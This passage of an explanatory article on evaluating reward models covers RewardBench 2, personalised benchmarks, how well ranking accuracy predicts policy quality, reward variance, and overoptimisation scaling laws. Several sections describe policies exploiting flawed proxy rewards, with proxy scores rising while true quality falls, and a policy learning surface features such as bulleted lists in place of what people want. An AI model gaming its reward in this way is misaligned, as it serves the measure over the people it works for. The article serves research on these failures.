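| Model 2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | Only the first |
| Model 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −0.2 | Neither |

An ordinary test with red as the chosen answer and brown as the rejected one would count all three models as correct, but they would affect a policy differently. If the starting policy names each colour equally often and β is 1, Model 1 makes red about twice as common as violet, and Model 2 makes it about 12 times as common. The second requirement compares one difference in scores with another, so multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the result.

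### Scores in 2025

The four best models in Malik and colleagues' paper had almost the same average score but different strengths. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, are general language models used as judges, and the other two are reward models.

| Model | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 55.3 | 81.1 | 65.7 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 77.2 |
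| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 69.9 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 76.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 76.5 |

Judges had a small advantage because the team tried two prompts with each one and reported the better result. One prompt asked the judge to pick the best of the four answers, and the other asked it to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, and they received partial credit when they did.

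Precise instruction following was the hardest domain for all four models. A reward model trained on general preferences may have learned to score clear and complete answers highly, but that doesn't help it pick the right answer when all four candidates are clear and only one follows an instruction to avoid the letter "u".

Scores on RewardBench 2 rose quickly. In July 2025, Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.1 overall and scored 66.3 on precise instructions, where the previous Skywork model of the same size had scored 40.6. That domain has only 160 prompts, so a score near 40 has a margin of error of about 8 points, and chance cannot explain a rise of this size. An undated Stanford page lists results from 188 models and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated.

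### Why scores fell by 20 points

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. The older Skywork model based on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 93.1 to 71.8. The change of format explains part of the drop. Under the assumptions at the start of this section, a model that ranks 93% of pairs correctly should pick the right answer out of four about 84% of the time, which accounts for roughly 9 of the 21 points the Skywork model lost.

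Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had also tuned their reward models to the first version of RewardBench. Scores on the two versions were more closely correlated among the reward models Malik's team trained than among models from other teams, as one would expect if the other teams had chosen their data and settings with the first version in mind.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found similar signs when they tested 31 open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, results on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

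But tuning is unlikely to explain most of the drop. GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not build as a reward model, fell from 86.7 to 64.9. Three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored about 89 on the first version and between 69 and 73 on the second. Harder items and the new format can account for most of the fall in these cases. Tuning better explains why the models' ranking changed.

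### Contamination

Benchmark items can easily get into the training data by accident, because developers assemble preference mixtures from dozens of public datasets, some of which share prompts with the benchmarks. The kind of text matching that Liu, Zeng and colleagues used removes many of these items but can miss reworded ones.

Scores can also be inflated even when no test item has entered the training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good reward models and publishes the one with the highest score on precise instructions. If their true accuracy is 42% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 49% by luck. In practice, versions of a reward model make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it grows with each version the developer tries.

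A separate problem arises when reward model benchmarks share questions with tests of language models. The correctness part of PPE uses questions from MMLU and MATH, which developers also use to evaluate trained policies. If a reward model and its policy both do well on those questions, the result may not carry over to others. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with 20 common evaluations and found no overlap. However, their safety prompts came from CoCoNot, which was already public, and the others have been public since June 2025, so later training data may include any of them.

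### Errors that accuracy does not measure

Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, regardless of the gap between their scores. Suppose two reward models each judge 100 pairs and score the better answer 1 point higher whenever they are right. Model A is wrong on 10 pairs, scoring the worse answer 0.1 higher each time. Model B is wrong on only 5, but scores the worse answer 6 higher each time. Model B is more accurate, at 95% against 90%, but its average Bradley–Terry loss is 0.60, compared with 0.36 for Model A. Model B could also do more harm in training, because with β = 1 an error of 6 multiplies the ratio of worse to better answers by about 400.

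Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match people's actual choices. When a calibrated reward model gives answer A an 80% chance of winning, people choose A about 80% of the time. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the accuracy unchanged, but a gap of 0.8 between two answers' scores becomes 8, and the predicted probability rises from 69% to 99.97%. Developers would then be training the policy as if a mild preference were nearly certain, unless they raised β to match.

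When Bai and colleagues built HH-RLHF, they found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. Developers need the choices of many people to test calibration, because a benchmark with one correct answer per prompt cannot show whether a model should have predicted 60% or 90% on a question that divides people.

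An average score over several skills may not show which model suits a particular user either. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, told VentureBeat that what counts as good performance depends heavily on the user's context and goals (*Your AI models are failing in production*). He recommended choosing a model by its results on the dimensions that matter for the task.

### Agreement with individual users

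*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular person wants. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with a list of the points the asker cared about. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them.

Human annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the criteria specific to the user, the chosen answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 in each subject area, and the rejected ones about 1.5. Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user. But the rejected answers were also rated less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones, so a reward model could get some pairs right without accounting for the individual user.

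| Scoring method | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Classifier that sees only the frequency of function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the list of personal points | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

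The Skywork model, which did very well on RewardBench 2, was only slightly better in arts and entertainment than a classifier that counts words such as "the" and "of". The classifier had a slight advantage because it had trained on other pairs from this benchmark. Still, the result suggests that the two kinds of answer differ in style. Ma and colleagues also paraphrased all the answers, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. The models were therefore probably not relying on exact phrasing.

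Only the method in the last row received any information about the user. Without such information, a reward model can succeed only where the user's preferences resemble everyone else's. The gap of more than 20 points therefore shows how much the missing information matters, not that the methods failed to use it.

Ma and colleagues also tested this, using up to ten earlier questions retrieved for each user, with the background the person had given. Adding this history directly to the reward model's input lowered accuracy. They then trained a separate model to predict the personal points from the history, and gave the reward model those predictions instead. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the result without a profile.

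They also claim that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. To test this, they ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the answers they produced, using best-of-16 and PPO with a policy of 0.5 billion parameters. A larger language model judged the answers against each user's list. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Accuracy on two older sets of personalised comparisons predicted answer quality less well, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

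With only six models, a random ordering would reach 0.37 about one time in four and 0.26 about one time in three. Ma and colleagues report that each model's accuracy is precise to within about 3 points, but that precision doesn't make up for the small number of models. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, was right on 49% to 59% of pairs in the three areas, yet it came second in both tests of answer quality.

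## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Developers mostly want to know a reward model's accuracy because they hope it predicts how good the resulting policy will be. They could find out directly by training a policy with the reward model and judging its answers. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is expensive and noisy, and that it is unclear how much the result depends on choices such as the algorithm and its settings. This test can also miss errors, because if people approve of certain answers for a bad reason when they label the training data, they will probably do the same when they judge the policy. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, so it would be a convenient substitute if its scores predicted the policy's quality.

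### Best-of-16 and PPO with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues tested this for best-of-N with 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Allen Institute model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. For each reward model, they selected the answer it scored highest on each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

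The team chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that it mattered less which one was picked. The 0.87 therefore applies when there is a lot to gain from choosing well.

The team then used PPO to train the same starting model with 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

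| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the policy's base model and prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately trained on reversed labels | 6.1, 22.1 and 41.4 | 20.8, 39.7 and 49.8 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
| Two trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from the policy's | 65.8 and 67.1 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
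| Three built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The nine matching reward models differed by up to almost 19 points on the benchmark, with no visible effect on the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO reaches about the same level with any reasonably good reward model. However, they report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their comparison would not show whether a reward model made the policy worse later in training.

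The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers, but they hardly improved the policy. The one with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5. Lowering the KL coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Tulu and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct even share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training.

The experiment does not show why the base model matters so much. The policy may have gained reward by imitating Llama's style, which reward models built on Llama slightly favour. A different base model is not always a problem, though. Liu, Zeng and colleagues improved a Qwen2.5 policy with the older Skywork reward model, which was also built on Llama.

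Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about +0.7. Without the three trained on reversed labels, it is about −0.7, because the highest scorers are the ones that did not match the policy. The benchmark can identify a very bad reward model, but in this experiment it did not help in choosing among the good ones.

### Letting people judge the policies

Malik and colleagues judged their policies with benchmarks, while Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) used human judgements. PPE had different reward models label a fixed set of answers, trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO, and put the policies on Arena for visitors to compare. A reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers that people had voted on was a good predictor of how well its policy did. Its ability to rank language models correctly was less useful as a predictor.

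This result is more encouraging than the PPO result, but the test was also easier for the reward models. With DPO on a fixed set of answers, a reward model never has to score anything the policy writes later in training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a reward model will work when the policy changes in response to its scores.

### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

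In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated human preferences using ten reward models. They trained each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, the standard that the other nine were meant to match, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold rewards.

For each pair, the team optimised a policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward, with the same settings. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy had achieved:

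The ratio is the change in gold reward from training on the proxy, divided by the change in gold reward from training on the gold reward itself. Both changes are measured from the gold reward at the start of training.

If the average gold reward starts at 1.0, reaches 3.0 with direct training and reaches 2.2 with the proxy, the result is 0.6.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. More accurate proxies usually produced better policies, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones.

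The most informative test pairs depended on the algorithm. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the result best when it was measured on pairs of one middling and one poor answer. For PPO, pairs of one good and one middling answer were more useful. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model soon has to score mostly good answers.

Accuracy in one subject was also a poor guide to PPO results in that subject. Accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, but only at 0.15 with PPO results. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so a reward model's mistakes on chat prompts may affect how well the policy does mathematics.

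For the same annotation budget, a test with more answers per prompt predicted the policies' results better than a test with more prompts.

These correlations are probably higher than developers should expect in practice. All ten reward models had the same base model as the policy, which removes the mismatch that caused problems for Malik and colleagues. The label flips were also random, whereas real preference data can contain consistent biases that a policy can learn to exploit.

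### A perfect ranking with a weak signal

Accuracy measures whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how this gap affects training. Its main quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores vary across the answers a particular policy tends to give to a prompt.

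Consider a simplified policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer. Raising an answer's logit makes that answer more probable relative to the others. Without a KL penalty, training changes each logit at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write an excellent, a fair or a poor answer. A flat reward model ranks all three correctly but gives them almost the same score. A steep reward model wrongly ranks the poor answer above the fair one but clearly favours the excellent one.

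| Answer | True quality | Flat model's score | Change in logit | Steep model's score | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 1.02 | +0.0033 | 2 | +0.33 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Poor | 0 | 1.00 | −0.0033 | 1 | 0 |

The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly and the steep model only two. But at the start of training, the policy's average quality rises 50 times as fast with the steep model. The steep model's mistake makes the policy produce fewer fair answers and keep producing poor ones for a while, but the model's much higher reward for the excellent answer more than offsets this.

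A KL penalty adds to the flat model's disadvantage. With β = 0.05, its optimal policy produces the excellent answer only about 1.5 times as often as the poor one, so even unlimited training would not help much.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for language models. They found a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so making the variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger, however accurate the reward model is. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that a reward model can rank almost every pair wrongly and still improve a policy quickly if it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

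The team tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a published reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.11. The other five had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers.

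The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation for accuracy is partly a result of including the compressed model. Six reward models is also a very small sample. The experiment favours reward models that raise the gold reward quickly. With longer training under the learned reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner than under ArmoRM itself and could even fall.

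High variance does not help if the scores are wrong. In another experiment, the team trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own score, but the gold reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, because a reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's.

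### Does normalising the scores help?

Multiplying every score by 100 would fix the flat model in the table. But Razin and colleagues had already put their reward models on a common scale, and some still had low variance. A reward model may separate answers well in general but give nearly equal scores to the answers a particular policy writes. Multiplying all its scores by the same number would also exaggerate the differences that were already large.

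GRPO rescales the scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains one answer of each kind from the table, the flat model's scores become +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the steep model's become +1.22, −1.22 and 0. The two signals are now equally strong, but the flat model ranks the answers better, so the policy's quality initially rises twice as fast as it does with the steep model.

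In this example, normalisation fixes the weak gradient but also magnifies any error in the small differences. If a phrase in the poor answer raises its score from the flat model by 0.03, that answer becomes the highest-scoring one and gets the full +1.22. Without normalisation, the same error would have had little effect. The KL penalty also has less effect, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.008 makes the reward about 120 times as large relative to the penalty.

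Normalisation can't help if all the answers in a group have exactly the same score, or if the policy rarely produces the good answer. If an answer appears once in 1,000 samples, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 would contain it.

The available experiments do not show how much this matters for real language models. For their main results, Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt but does not divide by their spread. They also used GRPO in the experiment with public reward models, and again found that different policies needed different reward models. The most direct test would be running GRPO with the compressed version of ArmoRM, but they do not list this among their additional experiments.

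### Errors that help

Some errors in a reward model may speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by their effect on how quickly the gold reward rises.

| Error | Likely effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| A poor answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy can learn to write the poor answer |
| A poor but common answer gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall on it |
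| An answer gets the wrong score, but the score is below the policy's average | Usually benign, because the answer would not become more common anyway |
| An answer that the policy hardly ever writes gets the wrong score | Benign for a limited amount of training |
| A mediocre but common answer gets a low score | Can be beneficial, because the policy moves on to better answers |

Their example of a beneficial error has one answer worth 1, one worth 0.8 and many worth −1. Suppose the starting policy writes the best answer 2% of the time, the mediocre one 28% of the time and poor ones the remaining 70%. Its average reward is −0.456. If the reward model scores every answer correctly, the formula above gives the following changes in the logits:

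- best answer: 0.02 × (1 + 0.456) = 0.03
- mediocre answer: 0.28 × (0.8 + 0.456) = 0.35

The mediocre answer's logit rises 12 times as fast as the best answer's because the policy writes the mediocre answer more often. If the poor answers are 70 different texts with a probability of 1% each, the best answer becomes less common at first. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer 98% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the best answer's logit rises at a rate of only 0.002.

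Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of −1. The average reward falls to −0.96, so the best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.04 while the mediocre answer's logit falls. The policy shifts directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of this kind, the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

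The error helps only if the policy writes the best answer at least occasionally. If it never does, the error only steers the policy away from an answer worth 0.8 without leading it to a better one. The time saved may also matter less than it seems, because a policy that has stalled on the mediocre answer is already close to the maximum.

The claim about rare answers also depends on how long training lasts. The proof requires the probability of wrongly scored answers to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run can become harmful if training continues.

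Shang and colleagues found a similar effect with rewards that a program can check. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. In one version, each satisfied constraint earned 0.5. In the other, a response earned a reward only if it satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, the policy could learn only that one under partial credit but both under the stricter reward. In some other cases with an easy and a hard constraint, partial credit worked and the strict reward failed. Evidently, GRPO's normalisation of rewards within a group does not always prevent a policy from stalling on mediocre answers.

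### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues proposed harm-aware accuracy, which counts a wrong ranking as correct if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the policy's answers average 1.5. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 0.8 and the rejected one 1.1, the ranking is wrong, but the item counts as correct because both scores are below average and training is unlikely to make either answer more common. If the rejected answer scores 1.9 instead, the item counts as an error.

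Developers have to sample answers from their own policy to calculate harm-aware accuracy, so the same reward model can have a different score for each policy.

The team tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each. They ran each combination three times with RLOO and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 or higher would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

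The advantage over ordinary accuracy is more convincing than any single correlation because similar results appeared with a different set of prompts, a different gold reward and an AI judge. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. The choice of test prompts made a larger difference. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set.

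### Right answer, wrong reason

Generative reward models write out a judgement before they choose an answer, so researchers can check their reasons as well as their choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models used in this way, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two models were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but their stated reasons differed in quality.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct choices with a wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Correct choices with a wrong reason, RRM-32B |
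|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The team trained a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO against each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer and gave +1 if it preferred the policy's answer and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy's average on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B, its performance collapsed during training.

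To check the reward models' reasons, Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair. For HelpSteer3, it summarised the human annotators' comments. For the other two benchmarks, it was given only which answer was better and inferred why. Gemini then judged whether the reward model had identified the same decisive difference. For example, a reward model might prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but cite the reply's bulleted list as the reason. It would rank that pair correctly, but a policy trained against it could learn to add lists instead of sympathy.

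The team then compared two ways of scoring seven reward models. Ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies (0.22 to 0.38). A stricter score, which counts a choice as correct only if the reason is also right, correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96).

Much of this difference comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published results give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score, which checks reasons, still predicts the results better, but ordinary accuracy also appears to have some predictive value. Lai and colleagues trained four of the seven models, two of them specifically to give reasons that matched Gemini's.

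Those two provide a fairer test because the team also used the same base models and data to train versions rewarded only for the correct choice. At 14 billion parameters, the two versions had similar accuracy on HelpSteer3 (76.3% with checked reasons and 75.5% without), but the share of correct choices with a wrong reason was 29.2% with checked reasons and 46.9% without. The policies trained with them averaged 61.7 and 59.4, respectively. At 8 billion parameters, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. Training on choices alone also made the 14-billion-parameter model's reasons worse, even though its accuracy improved.

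These results support checking a model's reasons, although its written explanation may not reflect what led to its choice. The method also relies heavily on Gemini to write the reference explanations and decide whether others match them. In a check of 53 cases, Gemini's decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (F1 score of 0.90). Several good reasons may exist for preferring an answer, so the method could mark down a sound judgement whose reasons differ from Gemini's.

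### Why the results differ

The strongest correlation, 0.87, is with best-of-16 sampling, which closely resembles the benchmark. In RewardBench 2, the reward model mostly picks the best of four existing answers, and in best-of-16 it picks the best of 16. Both depend only on the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but not always for reinforcement learning.

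During PPO or RLOO, the policy keeps changing, so the answers the reward model scores change too. The size of the gaps between scores also affects training, as do errors on kinds of answers that were rare at the start. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't measure all of this, even if its labels are carefully checked.

The correlation also depends on which reward models are compared. If some are very bad, accuracy will usually correlate with policy quality, because a policy trained on mostly reversed preferences gets worse. Among good reward models with similar accuracy, other differences matter more, such as the base model or the spread of the scores.

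The studies disagree about whether developers should test a reward model on their own policy's answers. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Razin and colleagues found that reward models accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own were poor at training the policy. The difference may come from how the two teams made their reward models. Wen's team varied only the number of random label errors, which should affect all kinds of answers about equally. Razin's team varied how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself, so some of their reward models were trained without any answers like the ones they had to score.

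Malik and colleagues advise developers to follow the training recipe of the reward model with the highest benchmark score, using their own base model and prompts, rather than simply download that reward model. Developers can then sample some answers from their policy and check how accurately the new reward model ranks them and how widely it spreads their scores, which takes far less compute than a full training run. Even the better measures leave much of the outcome unexplained, so developers would still need to train policies with the most promising reward models before choosing one.

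## What happens when a policy is pushed hard against the score?

Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. If training continues past that point, the proxy reward usually keeps rising, while the gold reward levels off and may then fall. This overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

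Plotting the whole rise and fall with human judges would cost too much, because it takes many judgements at many points along each curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a model. Their experiment had four steps:

1. InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, served as the gold standard in place of people.
2. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the team kept 10% for testing.
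3. The team trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels.
4. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The paper shifts the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scales the gold scores to a variance of 1. It includes the answers that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

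| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer when there were ten to choose from, but to a wrong answer involving a tornado when there were a hundred. Results for a single question can vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

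### How far best-of-N moves the policy

To plot those curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how much optimisation had taken place. They used the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the standard formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the starting policy is log N − (N − 1)/N. To derive this, let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer from that policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, u has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, because any of the N could be the winner and the other N − 1 must all score lower. Best-of-N therefore multiplies an answer's probability by N·uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over winning answers, which is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u is −1/N.

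| N | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 1.84 nats |
| 256 | 4.55 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.00 nats |

Once N is large, multiplying it by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, not an exact value. If a policy can only answer "yes" or "no", each half the time, best-of-N can at most make it always give the higher-scoring answer. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at N = 1,000. The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For long answers with probabilities below one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats at N = 1,000.

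### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and their values differ by method and proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in earlier sections. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the gains fade as the policy moves away from its starting point.

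Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β),

where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

with a gold reward of β·exp(α/β − 1). The following values of α and β are invented to show what the curves look like.

| | Best-of-N, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
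|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats (N of about 1,400) | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, a developer using best-of-N would have to sample about 200 billion answers to each prompt to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can over-optimise much more easily. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so ten times as many steps means about a hundred times the divergence.

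The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data already collected. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the start of training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0. The team tried formulas without this flaw, but these extrapolated less well or needed an extra constant. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which grew roughly in proportion to d.

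Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it, so the two methods can't be compared at equal KL divergence. Some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting the gold or proxy reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gain in gold reward, but it eventually reached a higher gold reward than best-of-N.

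### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew. Small reductions in β have a large effect because it appears inside an exponential. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.79 to 2.24.

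More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. With 2,000 comparisons, the average test loss was 0.686, close to the 0.693 of random guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times only reduced the loss to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The team was surprised that larger proxies did not need less data to pass the threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so they warn that it may be specific to their set-up.

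They also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether the loss came from a larger model or from more data. The evidence for this was weak.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's flaws sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. They tested only these two sizes, both small by today's standards.

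### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but at any given divergence its gold reward was the same as that of a policy trained without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping.

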